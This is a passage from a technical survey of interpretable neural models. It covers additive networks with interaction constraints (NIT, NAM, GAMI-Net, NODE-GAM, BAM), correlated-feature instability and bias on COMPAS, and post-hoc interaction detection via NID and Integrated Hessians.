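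with a small constant $c$, such as 0.01. The function $\sigma$ turns any number of paths into a value near 1, so that a feature with five paths counts no more than a feature with one.

Suppose one first-layer unit takes $x_1$ and $x_2$ and another takes $x_3$ and $x_4$. A second-layer unit with an open gate only to the $x_1$, $x_2$ unit has path counts of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and an estimated order of $2/1.01 \approx 1.98$. If its gates to both first-layer units are open, its estimated order is about 3.96.

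Setting $K$ to 0 in the version without blocks penalizes the highest interaction order whatever its value, so training determines that order instead of a preset cap. On a house price dataset, training settled at order 3 with an RMSE of 0.43, and on a bicycle rental dataset at order 6 with 0.26. With blocks, NIT reached the same errors at $K = 4$ and $K = 3$ respectively. The version without blocks needs smaller networks and doesn't require choosing $B$ or $K$, but it does not always find the simpler model.

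### Results on four datasets

Two of the four datasets in the 2018 comparison are regression problems. California Housing has 20,640 rows and eight features, and Bike Sharing has 17,379 rows and 15 features. Both targets have unit variance. The third dataset, MIMIC-III, contains 20,922 cases with 40 features from a public database of hospital records. The task is to predict which patients will return to intensive care within 30 days, and about 14% did. For the image task, Tsang and colleagues took 12,000 cat and deer pictures from CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 pixel values. They used 20 blocks throughout and chose $\lambda$ on validation data.

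| Model | California Housing (RMSE) | Bike Sharing (RMSE) | MIMIC-III (AUC) | CIFAR-10, cat or deer (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.676 |
| GAM | 0.506 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.829 |
| GA2M | 0.435 | 0.307 | 0.73 | did not converge |
| NIT, lowest $K$ | 0.448 ($K=2$) | 0.31 ($K=2$) | 0.76 ($K=2$) | 0.849 ($K=10$) |
| NIT, middle $K$ | 0.437 ($K=3$) | 0.26 ($K=3$) | 0.76 ($K=4$) | 0.858 ($K=15$) |
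| NIT, highest $K$ | 0.43 ($K=4$) | 0.240 ($K=4$) | 0.77 ($K=6$) | 0.860 ($K=20$) |
| Random forest | 0.435 | 0.243 | 0.685 | 0.793 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.445 | 0.22 | 0.771 | 0.860 |

The gain from each additional order is clearest on Bike Sharing. The target has unit variance, so the squared RMSE is the share of the variance that a model leaves unexplained. The GAM explains about 70% of the variance, NIT about 90% with pairs, 93% with triples and 94% with sets of four, and the ordinary network about 95%. The GA2M, which builds its functions from trees, has almost exactly the same error as NIT at $K = 2$. Because the two methods are so different, this suggests that the restriction to pairs limits their accuracy, rather than how either method fits the pairs.

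On California Housing, pairwise interactions are enough to match the ordinary network to within the variation between test folds, about 0.01. The three NIT results on MIMIC-III are also hard to tell apart, so the data give no reason to go beyond $K = 2$.

The MIMIC-III model for one of the folds at $K = 2$ consists of ten plots, six curves and four heatmaps, although there were originally 40 features. One curve shows that the chance of readmission drops sharply as a patient's minimum temperature approaches 40°C. One heatmap shows that the chance is also lower for patients with a higher SOFA score, an estimate of the risk of death. Tsang and colleagues confirmed that both patterns appear in the raw readmission rates and recommended that medical experts investigate them. If the dataset counts patients who died as not readmitted, that alone could produce both patterns, much as intensive care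 produced the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data.

The plots also need the same caution as those of a GA2M. Maximum blood urea nitrogen appears in a curve and in a heatmap with albumin, and albumin appears in two heatmaps but has no curve. The penalty limits how many features enter a block but does not determine how a feature's individual effect is divided between blocks, so a reader would have to purify the model before interpreting the plots.

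On the image data, NIT at $K = 20$ has the same AUC as the ordinary network. With 4.7 million possible pairs of pixel values, the GA2M had not converged after several days. NIT's 20 blocks of at most 20 features can use no more than 400 of the 3,072 pixel values. At $K = 10$ the limit is 200, and the AUC is still 0.849. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so NIT's result may be due more to redundancy in the pictures than to interactions.

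A further test supports this reading. In his doctoral dissertation, *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery*, Tsang (2020) shuffled the learned gates within each block before the second training phase, so that each block kept its number of features but received random ones. On Bike Sharing at $K = 2$, the RMSE rose from 0.31 to 0.6, so the first phase had found combinations that matter for that dataset. On the cat and deer pictures at $K = 20$, the AUC stayed at 0.860. Random groups of pixels worked as well as the learned groups, so the learned groups shouldn't be interpreted as discoveries. The effect on MIMIC-III was in between, with the AUC falling from 0.76 to 0.73 at $K = 2$. Tsang suggests that strong correlations between features may explain the small differences on the last two datasets.

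### What the gates count

The conference that accepted the work also published the three reviews of Tsang and colleagues' paper, and one of them contains a fundamental objection. Take the function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$, with features that are never negative. A network can compute it with two hidden units,

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_3 + x_4), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

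The sums are never negative here, so the maximum never changes them and the network is purely additive. Yet paths of nonzero weights lead from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the same unit, so by the path criterion that unit has captured an interaction. The reviewer concluded that the definition would classify all four features as entangled. The definition as published would not, because entangling requires two true interactions and a plain sum has none. But the objection does hold for the number of features a unit captures, which is the number the penalty uses.

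The estimated order is therefore an upper bound. Features that share a block may interact or only add, and the gates are the same in both cases. This is harmless for someone who needs to limit a model's complexity, since a block with two open gates contains at most a pairwise interaction. It matters more to a scientist who wants to know which features interact, since a block of order 3 might compute $x_1 + x_2x_3$, where $x_1$ doesn't interact with the other two. Because a block has few inputs, one could test for interactions after training by applying Di Cecco's four-point difference to each block.

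The same qualification applies to the entangling experiment. If a second-layer unit's input stays positive for all the data, its ReLU passes the input through unchanged. Such a unit only adds up what it receives from the two pairs, but it still counts as entangled. So the figure of nearly all units is an upper limit on how many combine the pairs non-additively.

The reviewer raised the paper's score after the rebuttal, reasoning that rewording could solve the problem. The published equations use the term "estimated" order, but the abstract still describes a penalty that acts directly on interaction order. The reviewer had also asked for tests on several polynomials of different orders, to see whether the input layer finds the right groups. The published paper still includes only one function whose true interactions are known, $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$.

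Another reviewer was glad to see the CIFAR-10 results, which Tsang and colleagues supplied in the rebuttal, but remained concerned that the ordinary networks were smaller than the NIT networks. According to the sizes that Tsang lists, NIT had hidden layers of 800, 600, 400 and 200 units on Bike Sharing, and the ordinary network had three of 100. Counting units exaggerates the difference, though, because NIT's blocks do not connect to each other. Counting weights instead, before any gates close, gives roughly the following:

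| Dataset | Weights in NIT | Weights in the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 13,000 | 22,000 |
| Bike Sharing | 52,000 | 22,000 |
| MIMIC-III | 9,000 | 92,000 |
| CIFAR-10, cat or deer | 1,240,000 | 650,000 |

So the concern applies to two of the four datasets. On Bike Sharing, the ordinary network did better despite having fewer weights, and a larger one could only have increased its lead. The image task is the only case where a bigger baseline might have changed the conclusion, and the shuffling test gives a stronger reason to discount that result.

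Tsang and colleagues acknowledge some limits. The first training phase takes longer with more features or more blocks. Anyone who does not know $K$ in advance has to train a model for each candidate value, which weakens their argument that NIT needs only one model while a GA2M has to consider every pair. Because the loss has many local minima, training is not guaranteed to find the correct interactions.

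### Later penalties on interactions

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently tested NIT in *An interpretable neural network model through piecewise linear approximation*, training it with $K = 3$ and 20 blocks on four datasets. It did worse than an ordinary network on all four. Its mean squared error on Bike Sharing was 0.090, compared with 0.071 for the ordinary network, and its AUC on a bank marketing dataset was 0.894, compared with 0.929. On the other two datasets, which concern spam and computer game skill, its AUC was only about 0.005 lower. NIT did slightly better than a GA2M on three of the four datasets. The Bike Sharing result fits the 2018 results, in which the error was also clearly higher at $K = 3$ than without a restriction.

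Guo and colleagues objected that NIT gives a curve for only some of the features, so they also built a variant with a separate component that models every feature with a piecewise linear curve and leaves the interactions to the blocks. They replaced $\hat k_i$ in the average with $\hat k_i - 2$ to steer the blocks towards pairs, but as printed the change does not do this. A block of order 1 contributes $-1$, which is less than the 0 a pair contributes, and for a given number of active blocks the new term differs from the old one only by a constant, so the gradient is the same. The variant had a higher AUC than NIT on three datasets, but its error on Bike Sharing was larger, 0.107 compared with 0.090.

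Di Cecco takes a more direct approach and penalises the interactions themselves. His training loss is the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the average squared four-point difference. This penalty is zero for the reviewer's plain sum, whichever units its features share. On California Housing, in a network with one hidden layer, $\lambda = 0.1$ removed 91% of the measured interaction, while the mean squared error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. Most of the interaction the network had learned was evidently dispensable, but removing nearly all of it, with $\lambda = 300$, raised the error to 0.470.

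The tradeoff is that Di Cecco's penalty doesn't give a list of terms. It has no $K$, and at moderate penalty weights the network contains small interactions of every order, spread over all its units. We can measure how far the network is from additive, but we can't break it down into a few functions. The measured interaction also never quite reaches zero, so exact additivity requires a further step that cuts connections, as NIT's mask does.

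The four-point difference gives a separate value for each feature, so Di Cecco could also track which interactions disappeared during training. Latitude and longitude had the largest values before the penalty took effect, and average occupancy had the smallest. By the end, average occupancy had the largest. Over 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between a feature's early and remaining interaction strength averaged only 0.25. The largest interactions in an unrestricted network are therefore a poor guide to those that a restricted one will keep, which is a reason for caution when building a GA2M from the highest-ranked interactions.

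In image classification, researchers use similar penalties to study how the order of interactions affects properties such as robustness. "Order" has a different meaning here. It is the number of other parts of the picture present when one measures the joint effect of two parts. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) introduces one loss that strengthens interactions within a chosen range of orders and another that suppresses them. In tests with AlexNet, an early image network, both losses changed the interactions in the intended range. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the strengthening loss trains the network to classify pictures using only the signal from that range, while the suppressing loss discourages confident predictions based on it. The resulting network is no easier to read, since it does not split into separate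 functions.

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, describe a hypothetical decision tree that can use functions of any order at its branches, with a penalty on each function proportional to its order. They consider it impractical on current hardware because the number of functions to search through grows exponentially. NIT avoids that search by adjusting all its gates at once, but as a result it cannot guarantee that it finds the right groups.

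Other additive models with higher-order interactions choose the groups explicitly. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that the number of possible interactions up to order $k$ grows like $p^k$, so including all of them is infeasible for most datasets. Liu, one of NIT's authors, also used this approach in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022), where a detection step picks the interactions before the additive network trains.

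## Neural additive models: a separate network for each feature or pair

Whereas NIT starts with every feature in every block and uses a penalty to remove most of them, a neural additive model (NAM) keeps the features separate from the start. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) give each feature its own small network, with one input and one output, and add up the outputs. No connections run between the networks, so the model is additive whatever its weights are. Each network's output is its feature's shape function, which can be plotted just by feeding in the feature's possible values.

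Potts proposed additive neural networks in 1999. They typically had one to five hidden units per feature, and a person had to look at plots to decide where to add another. Agarwal and colleagues instead give each feature either three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLU units or one layer of 1,024 units of a special type, and train all the networks together by gradient descent.

### Units that can jump

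The special units help the network fit the sudden jumps that real shape functions often contain. In MIMIC-II, a dataset of intensive care patients, the risk of death drops sharply where a measure of blood oxygenation equals 332. Doctors often do not measure it in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the mean, 332. A smooth curve would blend the low risk of these patients with the higher risk at nearby values.

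An exp-centred (ExU) unit computes

$$h(x) = f\left(e^{w}(x - b)\right),$$

where $f$ is usually a ReLU capped at a fixed value such as 1. The slope is $e^w$ instead of $w$, so a small change in $w$ can make the unit much steeper. Training starts with $w$ at around 3 to 4. At $w = 4$ the slope is about 55, and the unit climbs from 0 to its cap of 1 within 0.018 of $b$. It is constant on either side, so it can add a jump in one place without disturbing the rest of the curve.

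Agarwal and colleagues tested ExU units on 100 evenly spaced points, each with its own random probability of a positive label. A network of 1,024 ordinary ReLU units still fit a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data, while the ExU network fit the jumps much more closely. ReLU networks can represent such a function, and they learn it when every training step uses the whole dataset, so the difficulty arises only when training uses small batches.

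Units that jump this easily also fit noise, so NAMs need strong regularisation. Besides the usual penalties and dropout (switching off random hidden units during training), Agarwal and colleagues use feature dropout, which switches off whole feature networks at random. They also average 20 models trained on different random splits of the data. These were the results for four datasets:

| Model | MIMIC-II, deaths (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California Housing (RMSE) | FICO credit scores (RMSE) |
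|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM without pairs | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost (unrestricted boosted trees) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

On the two classification problems, the NAM and the ordinary network differ in performance by less than the variation between test folds. But the NAM's mean squared error is 30% higher on California Housing and 10% higher on the credit scores. House prices depend on location, and a model with one curve for latitude and another for longitude can't give a single city its own price level.

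ExU units and averaging several NAMs seem to matter less than the basic design. Tuning selected ExU units for two of five datasets, and on one of these, MIMIC-II, ordinary units did about as well. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021) found in *NODE-GAM* that averaging raised the AUC from 0.824 to 0.830 on MIMIC-II and from 0.975 to 0.980 on the fraud data, but did not help on the COMPAS reoffending data.

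The NAM and the EBM are about equally accurate, so the main reason to use networks is their flexibility. A NAM can predict several related outcomes at once and share curves between them. In an artificial test with six related tasks and 2,500 training examples, sharing lowered the mean squared error from 1.083 to 0.712. The noise in the data has a standard deviation of 5/6, so even a perfect model would have an expected error of 0.694. Sharing therefore removed nearly all of the avoidable error.

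### Adding pairs in three stages

A network with two inputs can model a pair of features in the same way. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, combine such networks with single-feature ones and train the model in three stages:

1. Train the single-feature networks and rank them by how much their outputs vary over the data. Add them to the model in that order and keep the smallest number whose validation error is within 1% of the best.
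2. Freeze these networks and rank pairs on the residuals with the test of Lou and colleagues. Train networks for the top pairs, 20 by default, and prune them in the same way.
3. Retrain all the remaining networks together, since pruning and freezing may have left them slightly wrong.

In the second stage, a pair is a candidate only if at least one of its features survived the first. This rule is called weak heredity; strong heredity requires both. The rule shortens the search, and Yang and colleagues cite a survey of published experiments in which interactions mostly followed it. But it fails on the earlier example $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, with features between −1 and 1. No feature has an effect on its own, so the first stage should keep no features, the second would have no candidate pairs, and the final model would be a constant. Dropping the rule made no difference to accuracy in Yang and colleagues'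 experiments. Most of their datasets were real, and pure interactions like this one may be rare in real data.

The second and third stages also include a penalty that discourages pair networks from repeating single-feature effects. For a single-feature function $h_j$ and a pair function $f_{jk}$, it is

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})\; h_j(x_{ij})\right|,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in data point $i$ and $n$ is the number of data points. Training adds these values for every selected pair and each of its selected features, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$.

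The earlier decomposition of $x_1x_2$, for features between 0 and 1, has the pair effect $(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12)$ and the individual effect $\tfrac12(x_1 - \tfrac12)$ for $x_1$. If the two networks represent exactly these functions, $\Omega$ is zero. If half of the individual effect moves into the pair network, both networks contain the term $\tfrac14(x_1 - \tfrac12)$. The predictions stay the same, but $\Omega$ rises to $\tfrac1{16} \times \tfrac1{12}$, or about 0.005.

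If all of the individual effect moves into the pair network, however, $h_1$ is flat and $\Omega$ is zero again. The penalty therefore depends on the first stage to put each individual effect in the right place. It also excludes any feature that the first stage dropped, so a pair network can absorb that feature's whole effect without being penalised. Purification is stricter because it requires every row and column of a heatmap to average to zero.

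A moderate penalty barely affects predictive performance. On a bank marketing dataset, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1 cut the total overlap from 1.51 to 0.03 while the AUC stayed at 0.933. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 cut the overlap to 0.0015, but the AUC fell to 0.919, slightly above the 0.915 of a spline-based additive model with no pairs. At that strength, the penalty apparently also prevents the pair networks from learning real interactions.

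The pruning is most useful when few features matter. In an artificial problem where only six of 100 features affected the outcome, GAMI-Net kept the right six features and two pairs. With 10,000 data points and noise of standard deviation 1, its RMSE was 1.04. An EBM, which kept all 100 curves and 20 heatmaps, had an RMSE of 1.80. The true function was smooth, which also favours networks over step-shaped curves.

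### Trees trained by gradient descent

GAMI-Net still ranks pairs with a separate test, whereas NODE-GAM chooses its features during training. It uses differentiable decision trees, so gradient descent can train them. A tree of depth $C$ makes $C$ comparisons and returns one of $2^C$ learned numbers. At first, each comparison uses a weighted mixture of all features. The entmax function computes the weights from learned scores and can make a weight exactly zero.

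Training divides the scores by a temperature that falls from 1 to 0, which gradually turns a mixture of features into a choice of one. Suppose three features have scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1. With sparsemax, the version of entmax easiest to compute by hand, their weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.3, the weights are 1, 0 and 0, so the comparison uses only the first feature.

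The model is additive because all comparisons in a tree use the same feature, and a tree can pass its output to a later tree only if both use that feature. In the version with pairs, each tree can use two features, and trees are connected only if they use the same two, in either order. These restrictions are exact only when the temperature reaches zero, and until then the model mixes features.

Chang and colleagues present this as automatic selection of pairs, but the model seems to have kept every pair. They report 67 interactions for Bike Sharing, which has 11 features in their version, and 154 for MIMIC-II, which has 17. Eleven features form only 55 pairs, but adding 11 curves and a constant gives 67. Likewise, 17 features form 136 pairs, and adding 17 curves and a constant gives 154.

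On eight datasets of moderate size, NODE-GAM and the EBM were about equally accurate. On datasets with more than half a million data points, NODE-GAM was usually better when the models included feature pairs. On the Higgs particle physics data, it misclassified 25.7% of cases, compared with 27.7% for the EBM and 21.0% for unrestricted soft trees.

### Reducing the number of networks

A model with 30 features and all their pairs needs $30 + 435 = 465$ networks if each function has its own. With the layer sizes used by Agarwal and colleagues, each network has about 6,400 parameters, for a total of about three million. A model with 100 features and all their pairs would need 5,050 networks.

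Neural basis models, introduced in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022), need only two networks. The first takes the value of one feature and outputs a set of basis functions $h_1, \dots, h_B$, which all features share. Each feature then has its own weights for combining them:

$$f_i(x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} a_{ik}\, h_k(x_i).$$

The second network does the same for pairs. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) uses shared networks with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 128 units and, when the model includes pairs, 200 basis functions. At those sizes, a model with 30 features and all their pairs needs about 250,000 parameters instead of three million.

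Sharing saves parameters but not much computation, because the second network still runs 435 times for every data point. Kishimoto and colleagues tried to include all pairs, but with more than 100 features, neither separate nor shared networks would run on a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025), in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks*, use the same network for all pairs of features. Its inputs are the two features and a short list of learned numbers that identifies the pair. Pairing a feature with itself gives the single-feature functions, so 30 features again make 465 terms. They designed the network for insurance pricing and report better predictions than other networks on French motor insurance claims.

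Kishimoto and colleagues reduce the number of functions instead. The analyst sets the number, for example 50 for single features and 50 for pairs, and entmax with a falling temperature selects the input for each function, as in NODE-GAM. The speed then hardly depends on the number of features, which they tested up to 50,000. On classification problems with 500 to 5,000 features, choosing features during training worked better than choosing them beforehand with a statistical filter.

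### BAM: pair functions anyone can describe

A model with few heatmaps can still be hard to read if each is irregular. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) limits every pair function to a single hill or valley with roughly elliptical contours. Eight numbers describe each function: the height, two coordinates for the centre, a rotation angle and four widths, one for each direction along the ellipse's two axes. Fifteen such functions and a constant take 121 numbers, plus the list of chosen features, while a single EBM heatmap can have up to 4,096 cells.

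BAM also chooses its pairs with entmax. If both choices are the same feature, the function becomes a curve. Because the result depends heavily on the random starting values, Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the version with the lowest training error.

With 15 functions, BAM had an RMSE of 66.0 on Bike Sharing, compared with 99.8 for an EBM without pairs and 49.4 for one with them. Its simple hill-shaped functions thus achieved about two thirds of the improvement that the EBM gained from pairs. BAM did less well on other datasets. Its error on California Housing was 0.589, worse than the 0.550 of an EBM without pairs, and its AUC on a diabetes dataset was 0.824, no better than logistic regression.

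BAM's plots are easy to describe, but they do not isolate interactions. A hill in the plot for age and blood pressure usually includes an effect of age alone, and BAM has no separate curve for that effect.

### Correlated features and unstable curves

The curves of an additive network show exactly how it makes its predictions, but they may be a poor guide to the data because equally accurate models can have different curves when features are correlated. If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, adding any function to $f_1$ and subtracting it from $f_2$ changes no predictions.

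Features that are nearly copies of each other are almost as much of a problem as exact copies. Suppose the true function is $x_1 + x_2$, and the two features have unit variance and a correlation of 0.95. A model that learns $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ makes $x_1$ look three times as important as $x_2$. But its predictions are off by $0.5(x_1 - x_2)$, which has a variance of 0.025, only 0.6% of the variance of the true function.

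Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found such disagreements between additive models trained on real data, the COMPAS records. A spline model showed a strong effect of race on the risk of reoffending, while a greedy variant of the EBM, which always updates the most useful feature next, showed almost none. The two were about equally accurate. The greedy variant may have carried the same bias through correlated features, in which case the curve for race would not show it.

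These models were trees, splines and similar methods, not neural networks, and Chang, Tan and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how each method fits the data. The NODE-GAM experiments show that networks are affected too. On Bike Sharing, three additive models, including NODE-GAM, showed bicycle rentals rising as the temperature fell below about 11°C and dropping sharply in summer. The single-feature curves from the NODE-GAM with pairs showed no rise in the cold and more rentals in summer, which is more plausible. Without the pair heatmaps, these curves predicted about as well as the other models, with all four RMSEs between 99.8 and 100.7. Warm weather and summer months coincide, so a model can lower one curve and raise the other.

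Agarwal and colleagues, whose NAM also predicted a higher risk for Black defendants, recommend training with race included and then setting its curve to zero. How much bias this removes depends on how much of the effect happened to end up in that curve, and deleting the race curve from the greedy EBM would change almost nothing.

Agarwal and colleagues intended feature dropout to spread an effect over all the features that could account for it, but tuning for accuracy set the dropout rate to zero on four of their five datasets. Plotting every member of an ensemble at least shows where the curves disagree, although members trained in the same way may all divide the effect between features in the same arbitrary way.

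Siems and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2023, a penalty on correlated terms. In its simplest form, such a penalty adds the absolute correlation between $f_i(x_i)$ and $f_j(x_j)$ to the training loss for every pair of features. If both functions are straight lines, making them shallower doesn't change the size of their correlation, so the model can remove it only by making one of them flat. For a true function $x_1 + x_2$ with correlation $\rho$ between the features, this loses a share of $(1-\rho)/2$ of the variance, which is 2.5% at a correlation of 0.95 and 25% at 0.5. A strong penalty therefore loses little of the variance when features are near copies, where the curves are least certain, but much more when they are moderately correlated. Curved functions can become uncorrelated without being flat.

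The penalty concentrates an effect in one feature, whereas feature dropout spreads it out. When features are near copies of each other, the data can hardly favour either approach, so the analyst has to decide which is more useful. Concentrating the effect gives fewer curves to read but can harm small groups. When Chang, Tan and colleagues removed race from an ordinary EBM on the COMPAS data, the prediction loss rose by 0.1% overall but by 6% for Asian defendants. The 6% figure is very uncertain because that group had 31 people. On census data with larger groups, the greedy EBM's loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

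## Finding interactions in a network after training

In an additive network, the architecture determines which features can interact. Post-hoc interaction analysis instead estimates the interactions from the weights or outputs of a network trained only for accuracy. The function $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ is a useful test case because we know its only interactions are the pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$.

A ReLU network can only approximate this function, but two networks with squaring units compute it exactly. One is the mixed network from the earlier example, which has two units that each square a combination of all four features and four that each square a single feature. The other keeps the pairs in separate units:

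$$x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 + \tfrac14(x_3+x_4)^2 - \tfrac14(x_3-x_4)^2.$$

### Neural Interaction Detection: reading the first-layer weights

Neural Interaction Detection (NID), which Tsang and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the weights of the trained network. Features can only interact if they meet at a hidden unit, so NID looks for first-layer units that several features reach with large weights. At unit $i$, a set of features $I$ has the strength

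$$\omega_i(I) = z_i \,\min_{j \in I} \left|W^{(1)}_{ij}\right|, \qquad z = |w^y|^\top |W^{(L)}| \cdots |W^{(2)}|.$$

$W^{(1)}_{ij}$ is the weight from feature $j$ to unit $i$. $z_i$ is the product of the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, summed over all paths. For ReLU and other functions whose slope never exceeds 1, $z_i$ is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit's value. The minimum makes a set only as strong as its weakest connection to the unit, so the strength is zero if any feature in the set has zero weight there. The set's total strength is the sum of its strengths over all first-layer units.

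To avoid scoring every possible set of features, NID scores only the two with the largest weights at each unit, then the top three, and so on. With 40 features and 140 units, this gives at most 5,460 candidates, compared with more than a trillion possible sets.

In the separated network, $x_1$ and $x_2$ meet at two units, each with $z_i = \tfrac14$ and incoming weights of size 1. The pair $\{1,2\}$ therefore has a strength of 0.5, as does $\{3,4\}$, and $\{1,3\}$ has a strength of 0. In the mixed network, all six pairs have a strength of 0.5, and so does the set of all four features. The two networks compute the same function, but NID gives the right answer for only one of them. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) make this objection more generally, arguing that two networks can represent the same function but differ greatly in their first layer.

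Regularisation makes the problem less serious in practice. The absolute values of the weights as written add up to 9 in the separated network and 14.5 in the mixed one, so an L1 penalty favours the separated network. NID trains with such a penalty. In the experiments on Neural Interaction Transparency, it largely kept the two pairs apart in the first layer.

Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten artificial functions of ten features each, with interactions of various orders. They generated 30,000 data points for each function, used a third of them for training, and measured how well each method ranked the interacting pairs above the others. NID had an average AUC of 0.92. Additive Groves, which compares models with and without each interaction, averaged 0.87, and a standard analysis of variance averaged 0.72. NID was also orders of magnitude faster than Additive Groves.

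Most of NID's lead over Additive Groves comes from a single function, on which NID had an AUC of 1.00 and Additive Groves had 0.67. Without that function, their average AUCs would be about 0.91 and 0.90. Tsang and colleagues also used the same ten functions to compare six ways of combining weights and chose the minimum, which may make NID's results slightly optimistic. NID's speed is therefore a stronger argument for using it than its accuracy.

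The preferred version of NID adds small networks that model the effects of single features, so that these effects do not create false interactions in the main network. The extra networks usually helped, but on a function containing $\sqrt{x_8^2 + x_9^2 + x_{10}^2}$ they lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70. A sum of three parabolas, one per feature, approximates the square root well, so the extra networks absorbed most of the interaction. NID also often reports linked pairwise interactions as one larger interaction. For example, it tends to report $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$ as a single interaction of order three.

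The ranking does not show where the true interactions end. To find a cutoff, Tsang and colleagues add the highest-ranked sets one at a time to an additive network until it predicts as well as the original. On California Housing, where longitude and latitude ranked first, two pairs were typically enough to close 99% of the accuracy gap. On Bike Sharing, it took about 12 sets, averaging almost five features each.

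### Integrated Hessians: second derivatives along a path

A method that uses only the network's outputs and derivatives gives the same answer for both squaring networks. The most obvious such method takes the mixed second derivative at the input, which can be zero where the function is flat. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned XOR ("exactly one of the two"). Its output is flat around all four combinations of the two features, so the second derivatives are zero at every real data point even though the function is a pure interaction.

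Their solution builds on Integrated Gradients, a method for measuring the effect of single features. One chooses a baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line from it to the actual input $x$, and accumulates the derivative along the way:

$$\phi_i(x) = \delta_i \int_0^1 \partial_i f(x' + t\,\delta)\, dt,$$

where $\delta = x - x'$ is the full step from the baseline to the input and $\partial_i f$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$. The values $\phi_i(x)$ add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Since $\phi_i$ is itself a function of all the features, one can apply the method a second time and measure how much feature $j$ contributes to the effect of feature $i$. The result, called Integrated Hessians, is

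$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \delta_i\,\delta_j \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 s\,t\;\partial_i \partial_j f(x' + s\,t\,\delta)\, ds\, dt, \qquad i \neq j.$$

Integrated Hessians correctly identifies the interacting pairs in $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$. The second derivative with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1 everywhere, so at the point $(1,1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, $\Gamma_{12} = \int_0^1\!\int_0^1 s\,t\, ds\, dt = \tfrac14$. The second derivative with respect to $x_1$ and $x_3$ is 0, so $\Gamma_{13}$ is also 0.

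The sizes are harder to interpret. The product $x_1x_2$ is 1 at this point, and $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ together account for 0.5 of it. The other 0.5 appears as an individual effect of 0.25 for each feature. These are not individual effects in the usual sense, because changing $x_1$ alone from 0 to 1 does not change the output when the other features are zero.

Because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero on every facet, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the finished network with a smooth approximation,

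$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \tfrac1\beta \log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right),$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The network needs no retraining. Each sharp crease becomes a narrow curved strip, where the second derivative is not zero, and a path that crosses the strip picks up the interaction.

However, a path that stays away from the crease can miss the interaction. For $\max(0, x_1 - x_2 - \tfrac12)$, with the input $(1,1)$ and a baseline of zero, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal along the straight path, so the value inside the ReLU stays at $-\tfrac12$ and never reaches the crease. With $\beta = 10$, $\Gamma_{12}$ is only about −0.017. The four-point difference over the same two values of each feature is $0 - 0 - \tfrac12 + 0 = -\tfrac12$, because it also uses the corner $(1,0)$, which is on the other side of the crease.

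For their main test, Janizek and colleagues trained a three-layer network to predict a randomly weighted sum of 20 pairwise interactions between ten independent features. They removed from the data the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly the error rose. A faster rise means that the method had found more important interactions. They repeated the test with five kinds of interaction, including products, maxima and $\tanh(x_i + x_j)$.

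They report that Integrated Hessians did better than every existing method on all five. But in the caption to the $\tanh$ results, they make an exception for a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, a measure from game theory. That index took far longer to compute, and with 500 features it would have needed about 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 predictions.

Janizek and colleagues used the method to compare two classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a language model, correctly classified it as positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network classified it as negative and had negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In a model that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, they also found a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, which external data confirmed.

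### Archipelago: switching features to a baseline

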